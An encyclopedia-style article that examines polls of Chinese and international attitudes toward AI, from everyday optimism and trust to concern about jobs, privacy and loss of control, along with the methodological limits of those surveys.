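# Surveys of Chinese public and researcher attitudes toward AI risk

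## What the surveys are asked to show

Since the late 2010s, pollsters, universities and research institutes have surveyed people in China about artificial intelligence (AI). Most of their questions concern everyday matters, such as whether AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks, and on these Chinese respondents regularly rank among the most optimistic in the world. A much smaller set of surveys covers whether AI could escape human control or cause human extinction, and whether developers should pause their work. Its respondents were mostly students, scholars and developers. Commentators abroad often interpret the optimism about everyday matters as a sign that China does not take the gravest dangers of AI seriously, and the smaller set offers a partial check on that interpretation.

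### From optimism to dismissal

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, made an early version of the claim that the Chinese public is more optimistic about AI than the American public. He was speaking at an Atlantic Council event on 29 April 2021, and *Can the US win the AI race with China?* (Malloy, 2021) summarises the discussion. Work had not been to China, but he said that everybody who visited came back talking about how hopeful its citizens were about a future with AI. He thought Americans had learned a more fearful view from films, television and books. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, quoted these remarks in *Artificial Challenged Intelligence* (2021), an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, and was unimpressed by Work's method. After looking at some polling, Ding concluded that he did not know whether the Chinese public was more optimistic.

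In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited polling in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39 percent of Americans, as evidence that wealthy donors had manufactured American fear (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Two months later at Davos, he used the same figures while warning that pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

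Neither man said that Chinese people consider an AI catastrophe impossible, but both treated optimism and fear as opposite ends of one scale. On that assumption, it is easy to infer that a country so hopeful about AI must give little weight to talk of catastrophe. A testable version of this claim is that most people in China think either that AI could not cause a catastrophe or that the chance is too small to justify any precaution.

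In the claim that people in China dismiss AI risk, "dismiss" can refer to how likely they think the risk is or how much priority they give it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one percent but wants emergency controls is not dismissing the risk, while someone who accepts that catastrophe is possible but would spend nothing to prevent it arguably is. A comparative version of the claim, that people in China dismiss the risk more than people elsewhere do, could be true even if the absolute version is false. Testing it requires putting the same question to similar people in both places at about the same time.

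### Whose attitude, and toward what

"China" in such claims usually means some mix of the general public, the researchers who study and build AI, and the officials who govern it. *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, treats a public poll, technology companies' product strategies and warnings from Xi Jinping as parts of one national mood. But some of these people have had far more reason to think about AI risk than others. A shopper who likes the AI assistant in her mapping app may never have considered whether a future system could resist being switched off, a question some researchers work on almost exclusively.

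The kind of evidence also differs by group. For years outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists and policymakers shared Western worries about extreme risks. By August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, saw mounting evidence that they did, drawn from research papers, public statements and government documents rather than polls. Most of the evidence about officials comes from speeches. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, includes Xi's call that year to refine measures that "forestall loss of control". A speech like that is evidence about policy, not public opinion, and neither can be inferred from the other.

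Attitudes toward AI also need to be distinguished, because the same person may expect AI to do more good than harm, think an AI catastrophe is possible, and want the government to regulate AI. The figures Sacks cited come from pollsters' usual net-benefit question, which asks whether AI brings more good than harm, so they directly measure only the first of these attitudes.

A hypothetical radiographer at a hospital in Chengdu tells an interviewer that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, because software that reads scans has shortened her queue. She supposes AI could cause human extinction, and would put the chance at one in fifty this century. She is also certain that the government should regulate AI. She works with a machine that saves lives but can also injure people, and she would not want anyone to run it without a licence. Her answers are consistent, but a pollster who asked only the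 first question would have counted her as an optimist without learning her views on extinction or regulation.

A respondent can consistently say that AI does more good than harm and still see a two percent chance of extinction, because pollsters seldom ask about AI's total effect over all time. If they did, one could object with some force that even a two percent chance of extinction outweighs benefits such as shorter queues. A common wording concerns "products and services", which are already on sale. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, which Ding examined, pollsters asked whether intelligent machines would "mostly" cause harm over the next twenty years, and a respondent can say no while still fearing a small chance of catastrophe. Zilan Qian makes a related complaint about the Chinese figures in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* (2026): one person can feel both enthusiasm and fear, and most survey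 questions are too binary to show the proportions.

Pessimism about AI doesn't reliably indicate belief in catastrophe either. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (a movement that funds much work on AI risk), told Roytburg that most people who fear AI are worried about cheating, bias and job loss rather than extinction. If he is right, a good part of the American pessimism behind the 83-to-39 gap may be unrelated to catastrophe.

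### Terms for the risk

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes mass death or the collapse of a society. *Existential risk* is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen that killed fifty million people, the harm would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would survive and could recover.

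*Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The resulting harm could range from months of expensive disruption to extinction. The pathogen case involves no loss of control, since the AI does what its users want. A respondent could therefore worry a lot about catastrophe but very little about loss of control.

Survey wording rarely matches these definitions exactly. GovAI's *Appendix B*, the questionnaire for a survey of American adults, defines a global risk as an event that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10 percent of the world's population. That is about 800 million people today, but a "significant negative impact" may fall well short of death. Ipsos, a polling company, asked respondents in 34 countries whether a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world in 2023, a scenario close to loss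 of control but far from extinction. An average of 27 percent thought it likely. The share in China was significantly higher, despite the country's reputation for optimism, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023).

Specialists have not agreed on terms either. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities whose planners included two Tsinghua University scholars, lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a separate research area and notes that different authors use definitions that are not equivalent. It is safest to interpret survey questions by the exact words respondents saw, in Chinese where possible.

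### Reading the samples

In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws households at random from a full list. An *online panel* is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys on the internet, usually for payment. Pollsters commonly weight panel answers so that age, sex and region match the census, but weighting cannot correct for other differences between people who join panels and people who don't. An online survey can still use a probability sample, as a household survey does, if its panel is recruited at random. *Research methodologies* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) describes a survey that used an American panel of this kind. A *convenience sample* consists of whoever the researchers could reach, through a campus forum, a mailing list or their own colleagues.

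Only random selection gives a pollster a sound basis for calculating how far chance alone may have moved a result. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

Interviewers for the World Risk Poll spoke face to face with more than 3,700 people in China, and 9 percent said that intelligent machines would mostly cause harm. Assuming a simple random sample, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 / 3,700), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 8 to 10 percent. National surveys usually select people in clusters, which widens the margin somewhat. With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the margin is about 3 points, and two such polls need to differ by more than about 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

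Other errors can easily be larger than the margin of error. Ding noted that the World Risk Poll left out Xinjiang and Tibet, which have about 5 percent of China's population. In the extreme case where everyone there expected mostly harm, the national figure would be 13.6 percent instead of 9, a shift five times the margin of error. He also noted that about a fifth of the Chinese sample answered "don't know", far more than in the United States. Excluding these respondents raises the 9 percent figure to about 11 percent.

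The margin-of-error formula still yields a number for a convenience sample, but that number doesn't apply to the wider population. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports three American results for the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a YouGov poll, 70 percent of 1,001 voters agreed. So did about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates, and 93 percent of 89 people surveyed just before a talk on AI risk that they had come to hear. For the last group the formula gives a margin of about 5 points, which can't be applied to Americans in general. The surveys took place at different times, which may explain some of the spread. Even so, samples from one country differed by more than 50 points on the same wording, which is a reason for caution when a Chinese student sample and an American national poll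 differ by 20 or 30.

### What would confirm the claim, and what would complicate it

The claim that Chinese people dismiss catastrophic AI risk would have strong support if large majorities of both the public and researchers said, when asked directly, that AI could not cause a catastrophe or that the chance was negligible, and if few of them wanted measures to address that danger. The result would also need to hold across different question wordings. How large a majority counts as dismissal is a matter of judgement. Nine in ten would be hard to dispute, but six in ten, with the others worried or unsure, would show a sceptical but divided population.

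Several results would complicate the claim that people in China are not worried about AI catastrophe. A substantial minority might accept that extinction is possible, including people who also expect AI to do more good than harm. Researchers and the public might differ in how worried they are, in which case no single statement about "China" would be accurate. Many respondents might answer "don't know", which is not the same as rejecting the idea. Support for a pause, or for safeguards against loss of control, would count against the claim more than support for regulation in general, since respondents may want regulation because of fraud or surveillance without having thought about catastrophe. Political pressure might also lead respondents to give answers that differ from their private beliefs.

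A high score on a net-benefit question, by contrast, should change the verdict very little, because the radiographer in Chengdu and a neighbour who thinks extinction by AI happens only in films would give the same answer.

Few surveys have asked people in China directly about AI risk. Savanta's *Global Challenges Foundation Global Risks Survey* (2017) reports that the polling firm ComRes interviewed 8,101 adults in eight countries, 1,031 of them in China, about global risks including AI. The fieldwork took place in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. The Elders' *Existential threats* summarises a 2024 poll that covered AI and reached 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia, but nobody in China. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024) describes publicly accessible Chinese survey data on AI of any sort as relatively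 rare. Its 1,028 respondents were recruited through online forums at two Beijing universities. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI), a Beijing body led by the AI scientist Yi Zeng, had earlier run surveys on strong AI and on a development pause in 2021 and 2023.

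## Cross-national polls of the general public

China's reputation for optimism about AI comes mainly from a handful of international polls of ordinary adults. The pollsters asked about different things, including whether thinking machines would harm the country, whether AI products are exciting and how often people use them. Where figures exist for both China and the United States, Chinese respondents are usually more favourable, but the gap ranges from 23 to 55 points depending on the question. The wording of each question therefore matters about as much as the headline percentage.

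### Thinking machines in the World Risk Poll

The 2019 World Risk Poll came three years before ChatGPT and is now mostly of historical interest. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019), a British safety charity, published it with the polling company Gallup. The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance (2020), which analysed the answers about AI, counted 154,195 respondents in 142 countries. According to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020), the question was whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions, often known as artificial intelligence" would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next twenty years.

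In 2019, 9 percent of respondents in China expected such machines to do mostly harm. Few people anywhere had used one, so respondents had to imagine it. Some may have pictured a film robot, and others the software that recommends videos on their phones.

Ding objects to that figure because of the missing regions and the many "don't knows". The "don't knows" matter more for the comparison with the United States. ChinAI calls their number in the American sample "shockingly low", so excluding them barely changes the American share answering "mostly harm", while the Chinese share rises to about 11 percent. The gap between the two countries therefore narrows by only about 2 points.

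Excluding undecided respondents also raises China's "mostly help" share by a quarter. The Chinese sample then looks more hopeful as well as more fearful, so the correction gives little support to scepticism about Chinese optimism.

Ding's point is stronger if some people who answered "don't know" were privately worried. If every undecided respondent in China expected mostly harm, the Chinese share would be 29 percent, or about 33 percent if everyone in Xinjiang and Tibet did too. These assumptions are absurdly strong, but even the upper limit they give for China in 2019 is only a little above the 28 percent of people worldwide who expected mostly harm in the poll's 2021 wave.

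Ding also cited two surveys that fit poorly with the idea that Chinese people are hopeful about AI and Americans are fearful. In a Gallup and Northeastern University poll, 77 percent of Americans were mostly or very positive about AI's effect on how people work and live over the next ten years. Yet the Oxford Internet Institute lists North Americans among the most sceptical respondents in the World Risk Poll. Americans' answers apparently depend on whether the pollster mentions work and daily life or machines that make decisions. The second survey Ding cited, by Kostka and colleagues, covered facial recognition in four countries. It found that 17 percent of Chinese respondents supported its use by private companies, compared with 30 percent of Americans.

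For the 2021 wave, Gallup polled 125,000 people in 121 countries. Worldwide, 39 percent expected AI to mostly help people in their country and 28 percent expected it to mostly harm them, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*. Eastern Asia was the most optimistic region, with 57 percent expecting mostly help and 13 percent mostly harm, according to the foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*. Because the region also includes Japan and South Korea, the 13 percent doesn't show that Chinese concern rose from 9 percent.

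The 2021 figures are relevant to Ding's worry about undecided respondents. In Eastern Asia, 30 percent gave neither answer, compared with 33 percent worldwide. At least at the regional level, people in Eastern Asia were no more reluctant to choose an answer than people elsewhere.

### Excitement and nervousness in the Ipsos AI Monitor

Ipsos has run an annual AI Monitor since 2022, in which respondents agree or disagree with statements about "products and services using artificial intelligence". In the 2026 edition, 83 percent of Chinese respondents and 33 percent of Americans said such products and services excite them, according to the Slovenian news site 24ur, which relays a CNN report.

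This result comes from a question about excitement and is easily confused with the 83 percent that David Sacks cited at the end of 2025, which came from a question about net benefit.

*Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, the yearly compendium of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives detailed results for the previous edition. Ipsos interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half in each country agreed that AI products "make me nervous", compared with 52 percent worldwide. Respondents in most North American and European countries were less excited and more nervous.

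A high score for excitement about AI is weak evidence about fear, even fear of ordinary AI products, because people can feel both. If 83 percent of a sample say they are excited and 40 percent say they are nervous, at least 23 percent must have said both, since the two shares add up to 123. Ipsos's results also suggest that the two feelings change independently. In India, the share who were nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while the share who were excited rose by 2.

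Agreement in China with Ipsos's net-benefit statement, that AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks", rose by 9 points between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Over the same period it rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain, so the upward trend isn't unique to China, although the European countries started from much lower levels. Ipsos supplied the 2025 Chinese data directly to Stanford, and Stanford HAI notes that they may not appear in Ipsos's published reports, which makes them harder for outsiders to check than the figures for other countries.

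Saving time appears to be one of the benefits people have in mind. In another Ipsos item, 78 percent of respondents in China expected AI to reduce the time it takes them to get things done, compared with 56 percent worldwide.

American opinion is also unusual. When Ipsos offered Americans a middle option on AI's current effect on society, a majority called the effect mixed, 35 percent called it negative and only 10 percent called it positive. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that in the 2026 Monitor, which covered 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their national economy worse. Canadians, Australians and Britons are also more nervous and less excited than most. Polls comparing China with the United States therefore compare one of the most hopeful publics with one of the most pessimistic, and both contribute to the gap.

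### Trust and enthusiasm in the Edelman poll

The public relations firm Edelman reports the widest gap, on a question about trust. For its *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), the firm surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of Brazil, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 17 and 27 October 2025. It set quotas for age, gender and region, and the Chinese sample came from the mainland only. Respondents rated their trust in artificial intelligence on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust. By that measure, 87 percent of Chinese respondents and 32 percent of American respondents trusted AI, up from 78 and 30 percent two years earlier.

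A respondent who chose six, one step above the midpoint, counts the same as one who chose nine. To distinguish more finely between attitudes, one can use a second question, in which Edelman asked people whether they felt resistant, hesitant, comfortable, enthusiastic or passionate about the growing use of AI. Edelman labelled the first two answers "reject" and the last two "embrace". In China 54 percent embraced AI and 10 percent rejected it, compared with 17 percent and 49 percent in the United States.

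So at least a third of the Chinese sample trusted AI without being enthusiastic about its spread. The label "reject" also somewhat exaggerates American hostility, because it covers people who were only hesitant. About a third of each sample (36 percent in China and 34 percent in the United States) fell between the two labels. The countries differ in how the other two thirds split between them.

Another Edelman result makes the Chinese trust figure harder to interpret. Among respondents who trusted AI, 85 percent in China agreed that generative AI was "being forced upon me whether I want it or not", compared with 48 percent in the United States. About 74 percent of the whole Chinese sample therefore both trusted AI and felt it was being forced on them. Chinese employers and officials may be pressing AI on people who are content to use it anyway. But a habit of agreeing with whatever statement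 the pollster offers would produce the same pattern, and would also inflate the trust figure.

Edelman could not run the corresponding analysis for Chinese respondents who distrusted AI, because there were fewer than 100 of them. Samples of this size generally have the same weakness for studying fear of catastrophe. If 5 percent of Chinese adults were seriously afraid of AI, a poll of 1,000 would include about 50 of them, too few to say much about who they are or what they fear.

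### Approval alongside concern in the KPMG and Melbourne study

Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran a larger online survey, questioning 48,340 people in 47 countries on their hopes and concerns about AI. The fieldwork lasted from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 68 percent of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI, 92 percent accepted or approved of it, and 10 percent believed that its risks outweigh its benefits. It describes people in China as more optimistic and excited than worried.

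It also reports that 67 percent were concerned about negative outcomes from AI. Since 92 percent approve of AI, at least 59 percent must both approve and be concerned, assuming the same people answered both questions. Likewise, at least 57 percent were concerned but did not think that the risks outweigh the benefits. Most Chinese respondents in this study, like the radiographer in Chengdu, therefore combine a favourable view of AI with worries about it. KPMG's summary names everyday or political outcomes, such as inaccurate results and manipulated elections, so the 67 percent figure can't be used as a measure of concern about catastrophe.

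The 68 percent who were willing to trust AI is 19 points below Edelman's 87 percent. The polls were less than a year apart, and trust in China had risen by only 9 points in two years on Edelman's own question, so timing probably explains little of the gap. The bigger difference is in what the polls asked. Stanford HAI describes the Melbourne team's items on trust at work as covering whether people rely on AI output for decisions and are comfortable giving AI tools the information they need. Acting on AI's advice or giving it one's data requires more trust than telling a pollster that one trusts it.

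### How often people use AI

Morgan Stanley found in a 2026 survey that 80 percent of its Chinese respondents used AI at least once a week, compared with 54 percent of its American ones, according to 24ur. Edelman found that 60 percent of Chinese employees and 37 percent of American ones used AI weekly at work. KPMG found that 93 percent of Chinese employees intentionally use AI at work, but its summary doesn't specify a minimum frequency.

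These usage figures do not show that people consider AI safe, since people also use things they consider dangerous, such as cars. Edelman also asked people who used AI less than once a month for their reasons. In China, 5 percent said that they did not trust the technology, compared with 43 percent in the United States. A larger share of the Chinese group, 23 percent, said that they had no opportunity to use it.

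24ur's article is also an example of how such figures are used in discussions of catastrophe. It contrasts American executives and researchers, who want to slow AI down because of an existential threat, with a Chinese public that it calls much less worried than the American one. The polls it cites measured weekly use, excitement about products and trust in government, but none included a question about an existential threat.

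### Polls that say less than their headlines

In June 2026 the London consultancy Public First published a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, but it did not poll in China, according to *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026). The survey measures what foreigners think of Chinese AI, so it adds little evidence about Chinese opinion. Respondents in 11 countries believed that China led in AI, while Chinese models had a net trust score of minus 8 (the share who trust them minus the share who don't). This score is compatible with any level of trust among Chinese users.

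Xinhua, China's state news agency, cites "a recent survey" in which 69 percent of Chinese people thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The figure appears in the text beside its video *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), which doesn't name the pollster or give the sample size, date or question wording. KPMG's summary for China also contains the number 69 percent, but for the share who consider current safeguards sufficient, so the match is probably a coincidence.

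The Xinhua figure is 14 points lower than the 83 percent that Sacks quoted, although both concern the balance of good and bad. Ordinary differences in survey design could explain the gap. People asked about the "risks" of AI tend to think of what might go wrong in future, whereas people asked about the "drawbacks" of products and services tend to think of faults they have already met. The response options may also have differed. Ipsos counts everyone who agrees with a favourable statement, but some of those people would choose "about equal" if it were offered, as Ipsos's own American result with a "mixed" option suggests. The Xinhua sample may also have contained more older or rural people. The figure deserves little weight until the survey is identified, because until then nobody can tell which of these differences matters most.

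### The figures side by side

The table gives percentages, with a dash where the source gives no national figure.

| Poll and fieldwork | Sample | What the item measures | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll, 2019 (ChinAI) | Over 3,700 in China, face to face | Net effect: thinking machines will mostly harm people in the country | 9 | – |
| World Risk Poll, 2021 (Lloyd's Register Foundation) | 125,000 in 121 countries | Net effect: AI will mostly harm people in the country | 13 (all Eastern Asia) | – |
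| KPMG and Melbourne, November 2024 to January 2025 (KPMG) | 48,340 in 47 countries, online | Trust: willing to trust AI | 68 | – |
| Same | Same | Net effect: risks outweigh benefits | 10 | – |
| Same | Same | Concern about negative outcomes | 67 | – |
| Ipsos, March to April 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 23,216 in 30 countries | Nervousness about AI products | Below 50 | – |
| Net-benefit polling cited by Sacks, November 2025 | – | Net benefit: more benefit than harm | 83 | 39 |
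| Edelman, October 2025 (Edelman) | About 1,000 per country, online | Trust: top four points of nine | 87 | 32 |
| Same | Same | Enthusiasm: enthusiastic or passionate about growing use | 54 | 17 |
| Same | Employees in the same sample | Use: weekly or more at work | 60 | 37 |
| Ipsos, 2026 (24ur) | 32 countries | Excitement about AI products | 83 | 33 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2026 (24ur) | – | Use: at least once a week | 80 | 54 |
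| Unnamed survey, 2026 (Xinhua) | – | Net benefit: benefits outweigh risks | 69 | – |

### Where catastrophe comes in

None of the questions in the table is about extinction or loss of control. The World Risk Poll comes closest because it is about machines that think and make decisions, which might escape control. But its question covered only whether they would mostly help or harm people in the respondent's country.

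One Edelman item touches indirectly on frightening scenarios. Edelman asked whether each of thirteen changes would make people more enthusiastic about using generative AI, and one was to stop reading and hearing so many media stories about "AI nightmare scenarios". In China 62 percent said this would increase their enthusiasm, compared with 38 percent in the United States. This gap does not necessarily mean that such stories trouble more people in China, because Chinese respondents said yes to everything on the list at high rates, with a median of 69 percent compared with 54 percent in the United States. The nightmare stories came last in both countries, 7 points below the median in China and 16 points below it in the United States.

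That difference is suggestive at most, because Edelman did not say what counted as a nightmare scenario, and respondents may have thought of mass unemployment or deepfake fraud. But it is some evidence against the idea that people in China have never come across alarming accounts of AI, or are unmoved by them.

The only cross-national result described so far that is close to loss of control is from the earlier Ipsos question about a rogue AI program causing problems in 2023, on which the Chinese share was above average. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one question about a single year and "problems" is a mild word. Still, Chinese respondents were not the least concerned about AI acting outside human control, though one would expect them to be if their optimism about products carried over to this kind of risk.

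### Whether China's optimism is distinctive

Commentators usually compare China with the United States, but the two countries differ in income and recent growth as well as in politics. Comparing China with other middle-income countries is a better test of whether any of the optimism about AI is specific to China.

Brazil is the only middle-income country in Edelman's poll besides China. 67 percent of Brazilians trust AI, which is 35 points more than in the United States and 20 points less than in China. On enthusiasm, Brazil's 35 percent is almost exactly halfway between the American and Chinese figures. Weekly AI use among employees is similar in Brazil (61 percent) and China (60 percent), and 76 percent of people in both countries think generative AI will help with energy use and climate change.

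Respondents in China were more optimistic about AI's effects on society than those in Brazil or the United States. Edelman asked people to choose between pairs of opposite predictions, and 74 percent in China thought that generative AI would bridge social divides rather than widen them, compared with 53 percent in Brazil and 34 percent in the United States. The shares who thought it would lift people out of poverty rather than force them into it were 73, 57 and 33 percent. Brazil, another middle-income country, thus seems to share a good part of China's lead over the United States, but not all of it.

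Southeast Asia resembles China more closely. In the 2025 Ipsos data, Indonesia and China ranked highest for excitement about AI. More than 80 percent of respondents in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Respondents in all four Southeast Asian countries, including wealthy Singapore, were also more excited than nervous. Outside the region, the KPMG and Melbourne study found that over 80 percent of employees in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used AI regularly at work, as in China, and that trust in AI was similarly high.

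A newer poll by the Pew Research Center, an American research institute, points in the same direction. It surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that people in richer countries generally worry more about AI widening economic inequality than people in middle-income countries. The article mentions no Chinese respondents, but if people in middle-income countries tend to worry less about this, a relatively unworried Chinese public would not be unusual.

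In the 2021 wave of the World Risk Poll, poorer people and people in poorer countries were the most wary of AI, and 51 percent of respondents in Eastern Africa expected it to mostly harm people in their country. The recent online polls show almost the reverse, with people in emerging economies among the most hopeful. ChatGPT was released between the 2021 wave and these polls, and the questions differed. The samples may also matter, since online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, more urban and better-off people. Stanford HAI gives Nigeria as an example, but also notes that the differences the Melbourne team found between countries remain after controlling for age and education.

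Income alone can't explain China's position, because the relationship between income and optimism reverses between the two polls, while Chinese or East Asian respondents are near the optimistic end in both. China is also not alone at that end, since Indonesia closely matches it on excitement. Comparing China with Indonesia or Thailand would be a better way to show that Chinese attitudes to AI are unusual than comparing it with the United States, whose public is itself an outlier.

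## What Chinese respondents worry about and why many are optimistic

People in China who are hopeful about AI in general often worry about particular things it might do. The most common worry is AI's effect on work. Fewer pollsters have asked about AI that escapes human control, but in a 2025 survey from Tsinghua University, about three in ten respondents rated it a high threat to China.

### Jobs and skills

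S&P Global (2026), a financial data company, surveyed internet users in China, and about half agreed that AI might replace their jobs. The share was about the same in the United States, even though Americans are far gloomier about AI overall. It was two-thirds in South Korea and India. The fear was less intense in China than in India.

Tencent Research Institute, part of the internet company Tencent, surveyed more than 3,000 internet users in September 2025, and nearly 80 percent feared that AI would devalue their professional skills, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*. Younger respondents reported more anxiety about work. ChinaTalk also cites a 2025 poll by the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, in which 71.59 percent of young respondents were worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". This item combines two worries,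 so a graduate who couldn't find a good job for reasons unrelated to AI might have agreed with it.

*Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (Wei, 2026) cites a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people in which 39.44 percent were concerned about AI displacing jobs in 2025, down from 60.5 percent earlier. The most common worry, at 45.79 percent, was that people who rely too heavily on AI would lose their own abilities. Sixth Tone's *Young Chinese Have Almost No Concerns About AI, Survey Finds* describes Generation Z as hardly worried about generative AI and mostly interested in making money from it.

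These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone can expect AI to make her skills less valuable without expecting to lose her job, and someone who fears for her salary has good reason to look for ways to profit from AI. The 21-point fall in Wei's figures is harder to explain, since PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* reports that Chinese technology companies have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. A change in the question or the sample could have caused a fall that large.

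National averages also hide differences between occupations. By ChinaTalk's rough calculation, 72 percent of Chinese workers have jobs that require their physical presence, compared with 47 percent of American workers. Chatbots threaten a bricklayer's job less than a translator's, so some of the calm among Chinese respondents may reflect the kind of work they do.

### Privacy, crime and surveillance

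Chinese respondents worried about AI and privacy before ChatGPT was released. Soo's *Increasing use artificial intelligence stoking privacy concerns* reports on a survey of 8,000 people, published in 2018 by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent Research, in which 76.3 percent saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy. Only about a third saw AI as a threat to their jobs. The respondents also believed that AI had great potential.

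*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of harms with a much smaller sample of 60 people from China and 52 from Germany. The researchers recruited participants through their own social networks, and most were young and well educated. Each participant saw 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, and rated how likely each was within ten years and how much personal risk it would bring if it came true. The table gives average scores on a scale from −100 to +100.

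| In ten years, AI… | Risk, China | Risk, Germany | Likelihood, China | Likelihood, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 100.0 | 40.0 | 55.6 | 46.7 |
| supervises our private life | 40.0 | 72.7 | 63.3 | 57.6 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 40.0 | 15.4 | 6.7 | 38.5 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 6.7 | 70.4 | −37.0 | 0.0 |
| considers humans as a threat | 6.2 | 40.7 | −22.9 | −40.7 |
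| destroys humanity | 14.3 | −20.8 | −19.0 | −54.2 |

Every Chinese participant who rated criminal misuse, the item closest to fraud, gave it the highest possible risk score. The domestic surveys above leave out fraud. Chinese participants rated AI surpassing human intelligence as riskier than Germans did, and AI escaping human control as much less risky.

Any single row is weak evidence, because each person rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so only about ten people from each country rated each one. Some of the scores also make little sense. German participants put the personal risk from AI destroying humanity below the midpoint of the scale, but gave AI that increases social justice a risk score of 83.3. Some of these participants may have rated how likely a scenario was instead of how risky it was, or misunderstood the scenario.

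The averages over all 71 scenarios are more reliable. Chinese participants saw less risk than Germans (3.5 compared with 18.4) and more benefit (21.5 compared with 7.1). Brauner and colleagues also estimated how strongly perceived risk and benefit predicted the overall value participants saw in each scenario. In the Chinese sample, risk counted about as much as benefit (coefficients of −0.46 and 0.48), while in the German sample benefit counted about twice as much as risk (0.72 and −0.34). So the Chinese participants were more favourable overall, but there is no sign that they ignored the risks they saw.

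Brauner and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues that compared German and Chinese samples. The Chinese sample accepted AI more readily, but the researchers found no such difference in fear of AI.

### Uncontrolled AI as a security threat

*Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), an annual survey by the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, measured concern about loss of control over AI in a much larger Chinese sample. The centre collected 2,000 valid responses online in July and September 2025, using quotas for gender, age, region and urban or rural residence. Respondents rated how much 17 security challenges threatened China, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). One was "Uncontrolled General Artificial Intelligence and Super Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Reality".

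About 30 percent rated this threat high or very high, about 37 percent rated it low or very low, and most of the rest chose the middle rating. These shares are approximate, since the published figures for each challenge add up to slightly more than 100 percent. The threat's average score of 2.86 put it 13th of the 17 challenges. Strategic competition between China and the United States ranked first, at 3.60. The use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields ranked seventh, at 3.05, and about a third of respondents rated it high or very high.

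The question combines how likely a threat is, how bad it would be and how well the country could cope, so uncontrolled AI's 13th place doesn't necessarily mean that respondents dismiss the danger. Nuclear war came 16th and terrorism last. Nuclear war probably ranked low because respondents think it is unlikely or that China could prevent it, and the same may be true of uncontrolled AI.

About 14 percent rated the danger of uncontrolled AI "very low", which suggests that most people in China don't dismiss it, though it doesn't show that they are alarmed. Fewer than 20 percent named technological development as a reason for insecurity in the world today, while 61 percent named regional conflicts.

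### Trust that the state will step in

These worries make the general optimism harder to explain. Xinhua suggests it may come from practical benefits in everyday life, stronger legal safeguards and a society accustomed to rapid change. The New York Times article in The Star gives similar reasons, but adds that officials may be silencing pessimists, an explanation a state news agency would be unlikely to mention.

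Safeguards reassure people only if they trust whoever enforces them. Far more people in China than in the United States tell pollsters that they trust their government, though some may not mean it. Some Chinese parents told the Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit anything harmful. The pattern is similar across countries. Stanford HAI finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

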